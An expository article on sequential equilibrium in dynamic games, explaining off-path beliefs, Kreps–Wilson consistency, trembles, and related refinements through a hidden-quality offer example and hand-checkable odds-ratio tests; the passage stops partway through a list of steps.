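# Sequential equilibrium and beliefs after unexpected opening moves in dynamic games

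## Why an unexpected opening move poses a problem

Sequential equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the behaviour rational players might settle into. Sequential equilibrium applies to dynamic games, where players move in stages and may have seen only part of what happened before their turn. Kreps and Wilson introduced it in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). They required every choice to be part of a plan that is best for the rest of the game, and noted that this means specifying what each player believes about the past, even at points that equilibrium play never reaches.

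The problem arises at points in the game that the equilibrium plans never reach. In an equilibrium, each player knows what the others plan to do. If something else happens, the player still has to respond, and a sensible response depends on why it happened. Probability theory has no formula for guessing the reason, because the event had zero probability under the equilibrium plans. The problem is clearest when the surprise is the first move of the game, because the player has no earlier play to go on.

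### The hidden-quality offer

A small game between a proposer and a responder shows all of this. The proposer can stay out, which ends the game, or make an offer. An offer is either good (G) or bad (B), and the responder accepts or rejects it without knowing which it is. The table lists the payoffs, with the proposer's first.

| | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer stays out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
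| Proposer makes good offer G | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer makes bad offer B | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The table leaves out who knows what, and when. Game theorists show this with a game tree, which starts at a single point, or node, and splits at each node into the actions available there, until every path ends in a payoff for each player. Here the proposer moves at the first node, which has three branches. G and B each lead to a node where the responder moves. The responder cannot tell these two nodes apart, so they form a single information set, which is a set of nodes that look the same to the player about to move. A player has to act the same way at every node in an information set, so the responder cannot follow a plan such as "accept if the offer is good".

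A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each action available at each of a player's information sets. In this game, the proposer's behaviour strategy consists of the probabilities of staying out, choosing G and choosing B, which add up to one. The responder's is determined by one number, the probability of accepting.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. One Nash equilibrium in this game is for the proposer to offer G and the responder to accept. The proposer gets 3, the highest payoff possible, and the responder prefers 1 to 0.

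"Stay out, reject" is also a Nash equilibrium. A proposer who is certain of rejection gets 2 by staying out and 0 from either offer. The responder gets 0 whatever it plans to do, because it never gets to move. Both players do worse than under "offer G, accept".

### Why subgame perfection does not help

The second equilibrium is suspicious. The responder's plan to reject keeps the proposer out, but carrying it out would lower the responder's payoff, and it survives in equilibrium only because the responder never has to act on it. The standard remedy for such plans is subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics* (Sandholm, 2019) defines a subgame as a part of the game that starts at a decision node, contains everything that follows that node, and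 does not split any information set.

If the responder could see the quality of the offer, the remedy would rule out "stay out, reject". The node after G would begin its own subgame, in which accepting gives the responder 1 and rejecting gives 0. The responder would therefore have to plan to accept good offers, and the proposer would foresee this and offer G instead of staying out.

When the quality is hidden, no subgame can begin at the node after G or the node after B, because it would contain only one of the responder's two nodes, and a subgame must contain both or neither. The whole game is therefore the only subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including "stay out, reject".

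This gap has long been known. Reinhard Selten proposed the original version of the remedy in 1965 as "perfect equilibrium". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that it did not deal with every difficulty in the unreached parts of a game and that the word "perfect" had been premature. The old concept became "subgame perfect", and Selten proposed a stricter one. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which a firm stays out of a market because the incumbent plans to fight, although fighting never pays the incumbent, whatever kind of firm has entered. Because the incumbent does not know which kind it faces, the whole game is again the only subgame, so the implausible equilibrium "escapes elimination by a technicality".

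### Beliefs, and a division of zero by zero

The next step is to ask what the responder would think on receiving an offer. The player who moves at an information set holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each node in the set. In the hidden-quality offer, the responder's belief is a single number *p*, the probability that the offer is good.

Accepting then gives the responder an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1, while rejecting gives 0. The responder should therefore accept if *p* is above 1/2 and reject if it is below, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. Whether the proposer enters depends on this belief. If *p* is below 1/2, the proposer expects rejection and stays out. If *p* is above 1/2, the proposer expects acceptance and does better by offering G, getting 3 instead of 2.

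Where should *p* come from? Ordinarily from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let *g* and *b* be the probabilities with which the proposer's strategy selects G and B. Then

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *b*).

Suppose the proposer stayed out 70% of the time, made a good offer 20% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Offers would arrive in 30% of plays, and two thirds of them would be good, so *p* would be 2/3. But in the equilibrium under examination the proposer always stays out, so *g* and *b* are both zero. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so it doesn't support a belief of zero, 1/2 or any other value.

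An information set is *on-path* if play reaches it with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, and *off-path* if that probability is zero. Bayes' rule determines beliefs only at on-path sets. Which sets are off-path depends on the equilibrium as well as the game tree. When the proposer plans to offer G for certain, the responder's information set is on-path and Bayes' rule gives *p* = 1.

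### Making beliefs part of the equilibrium

Strategies alone do not determine these beliefs, so a standard solution, according to Milchtaich, is to specify the beliefs as well. An assessment consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set, reached or not. In one assessment for the hidden-quality offer, the proposer stays out, and the responder would reject an offer and would believe it to be good with probability 0.2.

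It is now possible to judge a plan that nobody carries out. A strategy is sequentially rational if it is optimal from each of the player's information sets onward, given the belief held there and the other players' strategies. In symbols, write μ(*x*) for the probability that player *i* assigns to node *x* in the information set *H*, and *u*ᵢ(σ | *x*) for the payoff that *i* expects if play starts from *x* and everyone follows the strategies σ. Sequential rationality requires that, at every *H* belonging to *i*,

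Σ μ(*x*) *u*ᵢ(σ | *x*) ≥ Σ μ(*x*) *u*ᵢ(σ′ | *x*),

where both sums run over the nodes in *H*, and σ′ is any set of strategies that differs from σ only in what player *i* does.

The comparison is between whole plans. Bonanno (2015), in a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the example of a player who moves twice and expects 1 from the planned pair of actions. Changing only the first action would bring 0, so each step looks right when taken singly, yet changing both would bring 2. The plan is not sequentially rational. (The responder in the hidden-quality offer moves only once, so the complication does not arise there.)

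Add the demand that beliefs obey Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and the result is weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It is an assessment that meets two conditions:

- every player's strategy is sequentially rational, given the beliefs;
- at every information set that play reaches with positive probability, the belief in each node is the probability of reaching that node divided by the probability of reaching the set.

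The second condition does not restrict beliefs off the path, so any belief is allowed there. Sandholm and Bonanno both call this equilibrium concept "weak sequential equilibrium." Sandholm warns that different authors use "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for slightly different concepts, though everyone agrees on what "sequential equilibrium" means.

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out some subgame perfect equilibria. Sandholm gives an example in an entry game with almost the same tree as the hidden-quality offer. The entrant stays out, enters meekly or enters boldly, and if it enters, the incumbent sees only that entry has occurred. The incumbent does better by accommodating either kind of entry. "Stay out, fight" is a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, but it is not a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because no belief would make fighting optimal. Requiring the incumbent to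 have some belief is enough to rule it out, without restricting what that belief is.

In the hidden-quality offer, rejecting is right against B and wrong against G, so the responder's best reply depends on *p*, the probability the responder assigns to G. The assessment with *p* = 0.2 passes both conditions. The responder's plan to reject is optimal given that belief, the proposer's decision to stay out is optimal given that plan, and Bayes' rule allows any value of *p* because no offer is made. With *p* = 0.8, the same plans would fail, since a responder who thinks an offer is probably good should not plan to reject it. "Offer G, accept", with *p* = 1, also passes. The game therefore has two quite different predictions, supported by different beliefs about an offer, and play never tests the responder's belief if the proposer stays out.

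Another of Sandholm's entry games shows how much freedom this leaves. The entrant first decides whether to enter, and if it enters, it chooses between a foolish way and a clever way, which the incumbent cannot tell apart. Foolish entry is worse for the entrant than clever entry whatever the incumbent does. Fighting is the incumbent's best reply only if entry was foolish with probability at least 2/3. In one assessment, the entrant stays out but would choose the clever way if it entered, while the incumbent would fight any entry, believing it was foolish with probability at least 2/3. This belief contradicts the entrant's strategy, but the assessment is still a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because entry has probability zero and the belief is therefore unrestricted. The assessment is not subgame perfect, because the play after entry forms a subgame whose only equilibrium is clever entry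 and accommodation. As Bonanno notes, every weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but some fail the older test of subgame perfection.

Kreps and Wilson add a further condition, consistency, which is meant to close such gaps. It allows only beliefs that are limits of the beliefs Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability.

### What a surprising opening can hide

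How reasonable an off-path belief looks depends on what the responder is unsure about. In the hidden-quality offer, the responder is unsure about the proposer's own conduct, but the same payoffs are consistent with two other interpretations.

Suppose that chance fixes the quality before play begins, good with probability 0.9, and that only the proposer learns it before deciding whether to make an offer. Game theorists treat chance as a fictitious player called nature, and they call the proposer's private information the proposer's type. In one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, neither type makes an offer, and the responder would reject one, believing that it was probably bad. The responder initially assigned probability 0.9 to good quality, but an informed proposer's decision to make an offer may be evidence about quality, and conceivably unfavourable evidence.

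A belief about an unexpected move can be implausible even if it breaks no rule. In one of Rasmusen's entry games, the entrant is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the entrant knows which. Colluding with the entrant pays the incumbent 50, while fighting pays 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one. At even odds fighting is worth 30 on average, so the incumbent colludes and both types enter. In a second equilibrium, both types stay out because the incumbent would fight. It would believe that any entrant is strong with probability only 0.1, which makes fighting worth 54 on average, more than colluding. Rasmusen finds no justification for this belief, which implies that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

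Now suppose that chance sets the quality at the same odds but *neither* player learns it. An accepted offer would be worth 2.8 to the proposer and 0.8 to the responder on average, so both would gain from it. "Stay out, reject" is still a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, provided the responder would lower the probability of good quality from 0.9 to 1/2 or less after an offer. This belief is much harder to defend than suspicion of an informed proposer, because the responder would be drawing a conclusion about the quality from the behaviour of someone who had no information about it.

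In the original game the proposer, not chance, determines the quality, so the responder has no prior probabilities to keep or revise. The responder sees the offer and has to guess the quality. The same uncertainty arises when a proposer makes private offers to several people at once. Someone who receives an unexpected offer has to guess what the proposer offered the others.

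## The definition of sequential equilibrium

To avoid the division by zero, Kreps and Wilson take limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for nearby, fully mixed strategies. Their definition covers finite games with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they once knew or did. Write β for a complete set of behaviour strategies, one for each player, and μ for the beliefs at all the information sets. In the version that Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) give in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, an assessment (β, μ) is *consistent* if there is a sequence of assessments (β¹, μ¹), (β², μ²), … such that:

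- every βⁿ is fully mixed, so each action at each information set has positive probability;
- every μⁿ follows from βⁿ by Bayes' rule, so μⁿ(*x*) = *P*ⁿ(*x*) / *P*ⁿ(*H*) for each node *x* in each information set *H*, where *P*ⁿ is the probability that play under βⁿ reaches the node or the set;
- as *n* grows, βⁿ converges to β and μⁿ converges to μ.

A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

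Full mixing keeps *P*ⁿ(*H*) above zero, so Bayes' rule determines μⁿ from βⁿ. The only choice is the sequence βⁿ, which must converge to β. If β prescribes an action with certainty, the action's probability must approach one along the sequence, even at an information set that equilibrium play never reaches. Actions that β never uses get small positive probabilities, called trembles, that shrink to zero. The probabilities of chance moves stay fixed.

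At information sets on the equilibrium path, the limit is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for β itself. Every sequential equilibrium is therefore a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and any further restriction from consistency applies only to off-path beliefs.

A single sequence must produce the beliefs at every information set, for all players. Suppose two responders both learn that the proposer has made an offer, but neither learns its quality or sees what the other does. If the sequence assigns small probabilities *g* and *b* to a good and a bad offer, Bayes' rule gives both responders the same belief, *g* / (*g* + *b*), that the offer is good. This belief may be high or low, but it could differ between the responders only if each had a separate sequence. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes the aim as making beliefs respect the structure of the game, so that they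 coincide where the information is essentially the same.

### Trembles in the hidden-quality offer

In one equilibrium of the hidden-quality offer, the proposer stays out and the responder would reject. We can test whether a belief is consistent with this equilibrium by giving G and B small positive probabilities, applying Bayes' rule, and letting the probabilities shrink to zero. The table shows the results for four choices of trembles, where *q* is any number strictly between 0 and 1.

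| Probability of G | Probability of B | Belief that the offer is good | Limit as ε goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε² | ε | ε / (1 + ε) | 0 |
| ε | ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ε | ε² | 1 / (1 + ε) | 1 |
| *q*ε | (1 − *q*)ε | *q* | *q* |

The proposer stays out with the remaining probability, which approaches one in every row. The responder also needs a tremble, say accepting with probability ε, but the tremble doesn't affect the belief because the responder moves after the offer.

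So every belief from 0 to 1 is consistent. "Stay out, reject" is a sequential equilibrium with any belief of 1/2 or less that quality is good, and "offer G, accept" is also a sequential equilibrium. In this game, consistency rules out nothing that weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows. G and B are alternatives at the same node, the strategy of staying out gives both probability zero, and the definition provides no other basis for treating one as more likely.

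Consistency does have an effect in Sandholm's game of foolish and clever entry, where the entrant decides whether to enter and only then chooses how. Let the entrant enter with small probability *e* and, having entered, choose the foolish way with probability *f*. The incumbent's belief that entry was foolish is

*ef* / (*ef* + *e*(1 − *f*)) = *f*.

The entrant plans to enter cleverly if at all, so *f* goes to zero, and so does the incumbent's belief. Fighting is optimal only if that belief is at least 2/3. The assessment in which the incumbent would fight is therefore inconsistent, so sequential equilibrium rules it out, although weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it.

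If the entrant instead makes a single choice among staying out, foolish entry and clever entry, the incumbent's belief becomes free again, as in the table, and "stay out, fight" is a sequential equilibrium. Foolish entry is still worse for the entrant than clever entry whatever the incumbent does, but consistency depends only on the structure of the tree and not on the payoffs, as Graf and colleagues point out. In the hidden-quality offer, a bad offer could lower the proposer's payoff by a thousand without changing any entry in the table.

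Trembles are thus not forecasts of which mistakes people are likely to make, though some related concepts do restrict them in that way. Van Damme mentions Harsanyi and Selten's concept, in which all mistakes are equally likely, and Myerson's proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are much less likely. Myerson's condition would eliminate "stay out, reject" from the hidden-quality offer. If the responder accepts with even a tiny probability, B gives the proposer a lower payoff than G, so B must be far less likely than G. The responder's belief that quality is good then goes to one, and rejecting is no longer optimal.

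Trembles are also independent across information sets, because a behaviour strategy fixes the probabilities at each information set separately and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. An incumbent who sees an unplanned entry might suspect that a firm careless enough to enter by mistake is also careless about how it enters. The calculation above excludes that suspicion, since *e* cancels. Whether the definition should allow for it is contested. Kreps and Wilson had doubts about their own definition, and *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) corrected one of the claims made for it.

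### Optimal in the limit, or all the way there

Trembles came into game theory before sequential equilibrium did, with the stricter concept that Selten proposed in 1975, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. In van Damme's account, Selten supposes that a player at any information set may suffer "momentary insanity" with small probability ε. If the player intends to choose action *c* with probability *s*(*c*), the actual probability is

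(1 − ε) *s*(*c*) + ε *m*(*c*),

where *m*(*c*) is the chance, always positive, that a fit of insanity leads to *c*. The players know about these mistakes and choose the best intentions they can, given the mistakes. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the mistakes vanish. Equivalently, there must be a sequence of fully mixed strategies converging to β such that the behaviour β prescribes at each information set is a best reply to *every* member of the sequence.

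Kreps and Wilson use the sequence only to generate beliefs. Players must behave optimally in the limit, but their strategies may be suboptimal at every point in the sequence.

The difference appears if we change one payoff in the hidden-quality offer, so that a responder who accepts a bad offer gets 0 instead of −1. Accepting is now worth *p*, the belief that the offer is good, and rejecting is worth 0, so rejecting is optimal only if *p* is 0. The trembles in the first row of the table produce that belief in the limit, so "stay out, reject" is still a sequential equilibrium. It is not a perfect equilibrium, because under any trembles a good offer has positive probability at each step of the sequence, which makes accepting better than rejecting.

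Rejecting is weakly dominated here because it never does better than accepting and sometimes does worse. Many game theorists think no rational player would use a weakly dominated strategy, but Bonanno gives a simultaneous-move game with a sequential equilibrium that includes one. Van Damme notes that every Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game is sequential, though some are not perfect.

Dilmé (2023), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, relates sequential equilibrium to Selten's perfect equilibrium using vanishing trembles, which are minimum probabilities for each action that shrink to zero. Behaviour is almost optimal if players use an action more often than its tremble requires only when its payoff is within a small margin of the best available at that information set. Strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when they are the limit of almost optimal behaviour along *some*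 vanishing trembles, with the margin also shrinking to zero. Setting the margin to zero throughout gives perfect equilibrium.

In the modified game, let B have probability 1/*n* and G have probability 1/*n*². The responder's belief in good quality and the loss from rejecting are then both 1/(*n* + 1). The loss is never zero, which is why the equilibrium is not perfect, but it goes to zero as *n* grows, which is enough for sequential equilibrium.

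Both definitions require only one favourable set of trembles. Dilmé proposes a stricter concept, the sequentially stable outcome, which must be a limit of almost optimal behaviour for *every* vanishing tremble. Staying out fails this test even with the original payoffs. If the tremble on G is much larger than the tremble on B, the responder becomes almost sure that an offer is good and accepts it, so the proposer would rather make a good offer than stay out.

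### When the difference disappears

Sequential and perfect equilibrium disagree in the modified game only because accepting a bad offer gives the responder exactly 0, which ties with rejecting. If accepting a bad offer gave −0.01, rejecting would be strictly optimal for small enough *p*, and suitable trembles would make "stay out, reject" perfect as well as sequential. If it gave +0.01, rejecting would never be optimal, and "stay out, reject" would be neither perfect nor sequential.

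This is typical. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and Kreps and Wilson showed that the converse nearly holds. For almost all payoffs, every sequential equilibrium outcome is also a perfect equilibrium outcome, and almost all sequential strategy profiles are perfect. Blume and Zame (1994) strengthened this result in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, proving that for almost all payoffs the two sets of strategy profiles are identical. "Almost all payoffs" means that, for a given tree, the exceptions form a set of lower dimension than the set of all payoffs, like a line in a plane.

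Blume and Zame's proof uses another description of sequential equilibrium, due to Kreps and Wilson. A strategy profile is sequential exactly when it is a limit of equilibria of games in which the payoffs tremble as well as the actions. (In the modified game, one could replace the 0 by −1/*n*, with trembles that make good offers rare enough.) Perfect equilibrium allows only the actions to tremble, so the two concepts can differ only at payoffs where a small change makes the set of equilibria jump. Blume and Zame show that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe these sets, so they can jump only at exceptional payoffs.

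Payoffs in economic models are not drawn at random, and Dilmé points out that ties are common, for instance because some signals don't affect payoffs. Games about offers often have ties because a rejection usually leaves everyone with the same payoffs whatever the offer was. The theorem gives no guarantee for such games, so each one has to be checked. In the original hidden-quality offer, if bad offers are always more likely than good ones along the sequence, *p* stays below 1/2. Rejecting is then optimal at every step, so "stay out, reject" is perfect too.

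A further concept, van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, differs from Selten's in whose mistakes count. Under Selten's definition, players allow for their own future mistakes as well as those of others. Under van Damme's, they allow only for the mistakes of others. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, illustrate the difference with two small games:

- A player can keep the next move or hand it to someone else. Whoever moves chooses between a payoff of 1 for both and 0 for both. Handing the move over is part of a perfect equilibrium if the player fears their own slips more than the other person's. It is not part of a quasi-perfect one, because keeping the move and choosing correctly weakly dominates it.
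- A player acting alone can take 1 at once, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. Waiting is quasi-perfect, since the player ignores the chance of slipping later. It is not perfect.

In some games, the sets of perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria have no member in common, but every equilibrium of either kind is sequential. Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that all three concepts coincide for almost all payoffs. Both of the small games above contain ties. For most purposes, then, the choice among the concepts is a matter of convenience, and Kreps and Wilson argued that it is "vastly easier" to verify that an equilibrium is sequential than that it is perfect.

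### Existence and subgame perfection

Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium. A short proof uses the existence of perfect equilibria. For any given mistake probabilities, the game with mistakes has a Nash equilibrium. Because the set of behaviour strategies is closed and bounded, some sequence of these equilibria converges as the mistake probabilities shrink to zero. The accompanying beliefs converge along a further subsequence. The limit is a perfect equilibrium with consistent beliefs, and therefore a sequential equilibrium.

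An example by van Damme shows that finiteness matters here. The proposer's type *t* is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The proposer knows *t* and chooses a number *x* from 0 to 2. The responder sees *x* but not *t*, and chooses a number *y* in the same range. The proposer gets (*x* − *t*)(*y* − *t*) and the responder gets (1 − *x*)*y*. The responder's best choice is *y* = 2 if *x* is below 1 and *y* = 0 if *x* is above 1. If *x* = 1, every *y* is equally good for the responder.

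A proposer of type 0 gets *xy*, which approaches 2 as *x* rises towards 1, so this type has a best choice only if the responder answers *x* = 1 with *y* = 2. A proposer of type 2 gets (2 − *x*)(2 − *y*), which approaches 2 as *x* falls towards 1, so this type has a best choice only if the responder answers *x* = 1 with *y* = 0. The responder cannot do both, so there is no sequential equilibrium, even though the payoffs are continuous. Models where an offer can be any amount of money in a range therefore need their own existence argument.

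Kreps and Wilson also proved that the strategies in a sequential equilibrium are subgame perfect. Play can enter a subgame only through its first node, so the probability of reaching that node is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' formula at every information set in the subgame. As in Sandholm's entry game, this probability cancels, however small it is. Beliefs in the subgame therefore depend only on the strategies in it, as if the game had started there, and sequential rationality then makes those strategies a Nash equilibrium of the subgame.

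### Checking one deviation at a time

Checking sequential rationality means comparing whole plans, and there can be many of them. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 plans, even without randomising. It would be much easier to check one information set at a time, holding the rest of the plan fixed.

*The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996) shows that if beliefs are consistent and no player can gain by changing behaviour at a single information set, then no player can gain by changing a whole plan. Game theorists call this the one-deviation property.

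Checking for profitable deviations one action at a time can fail when beliefs are inconsistent. In Bonanno's example, a player can gain only by changing two actions together. The player is unsure which of two openings, *s* or *t*, has occurred. The player can stop immediately, for a payoff of 1 if the opening was *s*, or continue and choose between *e* and *f*. The player learns nothing about the opening by continuing. After *s*, *e* gives 0 and *f* gives 2; after *t*, *e* gives 1 and *f* gives 0.

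Suppose the player is certain of *s* at the first move but would be certain of *t* at the second. The player plans to stop, and to choose *e* if play continues anyway. Given the belief at the first move, continuing and then choosing *f* would be better than this plan. Checking one move at a time misses this, because *e* is better than *f* given the belief at the second move.

The problem is the switch from *s* to *t*, because the player has seen nothing that could justify it. Under any fully mixed strategies, the probability of continuing cancels from Bayes' formula, so the two beliefs must be the same. A player who remained certain of *s* would see at the second move that *f* is better than *e*, so checking one move at a time would reveal the faulty plan.

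The argument needs a player's later beliefs to follow from the same player's earlier ones, so that the value of a plan at one information set is an average of its values at the sets that follow. This is much weaker than full consistency. Hendon and colleagues assumed only pre-consistency, and Graf and colleagues note that Perea (2002) weakened this further, to updating consistency. Updating consistency requires players to revise their own earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies, but it does not restrict a responder's initial belief after an unexpected offer.

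## Checking consistency across histories by hand

One suitable sequence of fully mixed strategies is enough to show that an assessment is consistent. Bonanno notes that showing inconsistency is harder because it means ruling out every possible sequence. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the definition gives no explicit guidance on how to construct a sequence. In small games, both tasks are manageable using the odds between pairs of histories. A history is the list of actions that leads to a node, so each node has exactly one.

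### The odds-ratio test

Let *x* and *y* be two histories in the same information set *H*. Under fully mixed strategies, the probability of reaching *H* cancels from the ratio of their beliefs:

μⁿ(*x*) / μⁿ(*y*) = *P*ⁿ(*x*) / *P*ⁿ(*y*).

Each *P*ⁿ is a product of action probabilities, so any action that appears in both histories cancels. The odds depend only on the actions that the histories do not share. Graf and colleagues build their computations on these ratios, but they are also useful with pencil and paper:

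1. In each information set, pick a history with positive belief and write down the odds of every other history against it.
2. Cancel the actions that the two histories have in common.
3. Require each ratio to converge to the ratio of the beliefs, and each action's probability to converge to its probability under the strategy.
4. Look for a single set of trembles that meets all these requirements.

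The assessment is consistent exactly when such trembles exist. Chance moves enter the ratios as constants.

In the hidden-quality offer, the histories G and B have no action in common, which is why every belief was consistent there.

Failing to find trembles proves nothing, since someone else might find them. But it is often possible to multiply several ratios together so that the trembles cancel or vanish in the limit. What remains is a condition on the beliefs that holds for every sequence, so an assessment that violates it is inconsistent. (The linear-system test that Graf and colleagues use makes the search for such conditions mechanical.)

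### A second surprise that cancels

Suppose the proposer can offer S, A or B, and offers S in equilibrium. Responder 1 learns only whether the offer was S. If it was not, responder 1 can drop the offer, as its strategy prescribes, or forward it to responder 2. Responder 2 therefore moves only if both the proposer and responder 1 have deviated, and it also does not know whether the offer was A or B.

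Let *a* and *b* be the small probabilities of offers A and B, and let *r* be the small probability that responder 1 forwards the offer. The odds of A to B are

- *a* / *b* for responder 1;
- *ar* / *br* = *a* / *b* for responder 2.

The probability of the second surprise cancels from the odds of A against B at every step of the sequence, so the two responders must hold the same odds in the limit. Responder 1 can have any belief about A and B, but responder 2 must share it.

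In Bonanno's example, which has this structure, an observer who learns that the offer was not S becomes certain that it was A. On learning that responder 1 has also done something unexpected, the observer becomes certain that the offer was B instead. Consistency rules out this switch, even though the observer has now been surprised twice, because responder 1 could not tell A from B, so forwarding the offer is not evidence about which it was. For the same reason, if responder 1 thinks A and B equally likely, responder 2 cannot think B three times as likely as A.

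If responder 1 could see the offer, forwarding A and forwarding B would be separate actions with separate trembles, *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ. Responder 2's odds would then be *ar*ₐ / *br*ᵦ, which can converge to any value, even if A is far more likely than B to begin with.

Pimienta (2009), in *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments*, discusses the same tree and notes that Kreps and Wilson linked this agreement to a principle of "common knowledge" for beliefs. The cancellation occurs whether or not forwarding is a surprise, so responder 2 would have to share responder 1's belief even if responder 1's strategy were to forward every unexpected offer.

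Sometimes the test determines only part of a belief. In another of Bonanno's examples, recast here in terms of offers, the proposer has a third unexpected offer, C, which goes directly to responder 2. A forwarded B reaches responder 2 only after another player makes a move that the equilibrium prescribes with probability *f*. Responder 2 cannot tell the three routes apart.

Suppose responder 1 considers A and B equally likely, while responder 2 assigns 1/5 to A, 2/5 to B and 2/5 to C. Responder 2's odds of B to A are (*b*/*a*) × *f*. Both factors converge to 1, but the stated beliefs require odds of 2, so the assessment is inconsistent. The probability of C appears in no other ratio, so responder 2 can give C any weight. Responder 2 must split any remaining weight equally between A and B.

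### Beliefs that pass separately and fail together

A belief can be acceptable by itself and still conflict with a belief elsewhere in the tree. Pimienta gives an example based on a signalling game, in which an informed player (here, the proposer) moves first and an uninformed player (the responder) replies. Chance makes the proposer type 1 with probability α and type 2 otherwise. The proposer learns its type and either ends the game or continues. If it continues, it makes offer U or D. The responder sees the offer but not the type.

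In the assessment to be tested, both types end the game. If they continued, type 1 would offer U and type 2 would offer D, but the responder believes that U comes from type 2 and D from type 1.

The two histories that end in U share no action, and neither do the two that end in D. Either inference would be allowed if it were the only one. To test them together, let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the probabilities that types 1 and 2 continue. Let *d*₁ be the probability that type 1 then offers D, and *u*₂ the probability that type 2 then offers U. The odds in favour of the responder's inferences are

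- after U, type 2 against type 1: (1 − α)*c*₂*u*₂ / α*c*₁(1 − *d*₁);
- after D, type 1 against type 2: α*c*₁*d*₁ / (1 − α)*c*₂(1 − *u*₂).

When we multiply the two odds, the chance probabilities and the probabilities of continuing cancel, leaving *u*₂*d*₁ / [(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *u*₂)]. This goes to zero because both *u*₂ and *d*₁ do. For the responder to be certain in both inferences, both odds would have to go to infinity, so the assessment is not consistent. The calculation also proves the stronger result that if the responder gives any weight to type 2 after U, it must give none to type 1 after D.

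Pimienta traces restrictions of this kind to actions that lie on the paths to more than one node. Here, each type's decision to continue precedes both of the offers that type could make. If the game had no option to end early, the responder could hold any belief about the type after an offer that neither type makes.

### Two deviations among four players

The next example, from *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026), involves a single off-path information set with six histories. Players 1 to 4 each choose L or R, and the strategies prescribe R for all of them. Player 5 then learns how many of them chose L, in this case two, but not which ones.

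Write *p*₁₂ for player 5's belief that players 1 and 2 chose L, and similarly for the other five pairs. Let *t*ᵢ be the probability that player *i* chooses L, and let *o*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ / (1 − *t*ᵢ) be the corresponding odds. The probability that exactly players 1 and 2 choose L is

*t*₁*t*₂(1 − *t*₃)(1 − *t*₄) = *o*₁*o*₂ × (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)(1 − *t*₃)(1 − *t*₄).

The product of the four brackets is the same for all six pairs, so it cancels from the beliefs. If *K* is the sum of *o*ᵢ*o*ⱼ over the six pairs, each belief is *p*ᵢⱼ = *o*ᵢ*o*ⱼ / *K*. Multiplying the belief in any pair by the belief in the opposite pair gives *o*₁*o*₂*o*₃*o*₄ / *K*², whichever pair we start from. Therefore

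*p*₁₂*p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃*p*₂₄ = *p*₁₄*p*₂₃.

This holds for all fully mixed strategies, so it also holds in the limit. Consider three beliefs that player 5 might have:

- **All six pairs equally likely.** Each product is 1/36. If every player chooses L with probability ε, all six histories have the same probability, so the belief is consistent.
- **Half on {1,2} and half on {3,4}.** The first product is 1/4 and the other two are zero, so the belief is inconsistent.
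- **Half on {1,2} and half on {1,3}.** All three products are zero, so the equations hold. Let players 1 to 4 choose L with probabilities ε, ε², ε² and ε³. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} then have probabilities of order ε³, while the other pairs have probabilities of order ε⁴ or ε⁵. In the limit, the two larger ones share the belief equally, so it is consistent.

Player 5 cannot consistently give {1,2} and {3,4} equal probability while giving {1,3} and {2,4} zero probability. To give {1,2} positive probability and {1,3} zero, player 5 must think player 3 infinitely less likely than player 2 to have chosen L. To give {2,4} zero as well, player 5 must think player 4 infinitely less likely than player 1 to have chosen L. Together, these beliefs make {3,4} infinitely less likely than {1,2}.

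In this game the equations are sufficient as well as necessary. If all six beliefs are positive, the equations can be solved for the odds *o*ᵢ. If any belief is zero, all three products must be zero. The pairs with positive belief then either all include a particular player or all exclude one, and trembles are easy to find in both cases.

### Orders of smallness

In the last of the three beliefs, only the powers of ε determined which pairs survived. Multiplying powers of ε means adding their exponents, so there is no need to write out the probabilities at all. The exponent is the action's order of smallness. The method of orders has four steps:

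1. Give order 0 to every action that the strategies use, and a positive whole number to every action that they do not use.
2. Add up the orders along each history, counting chance moves as 0.
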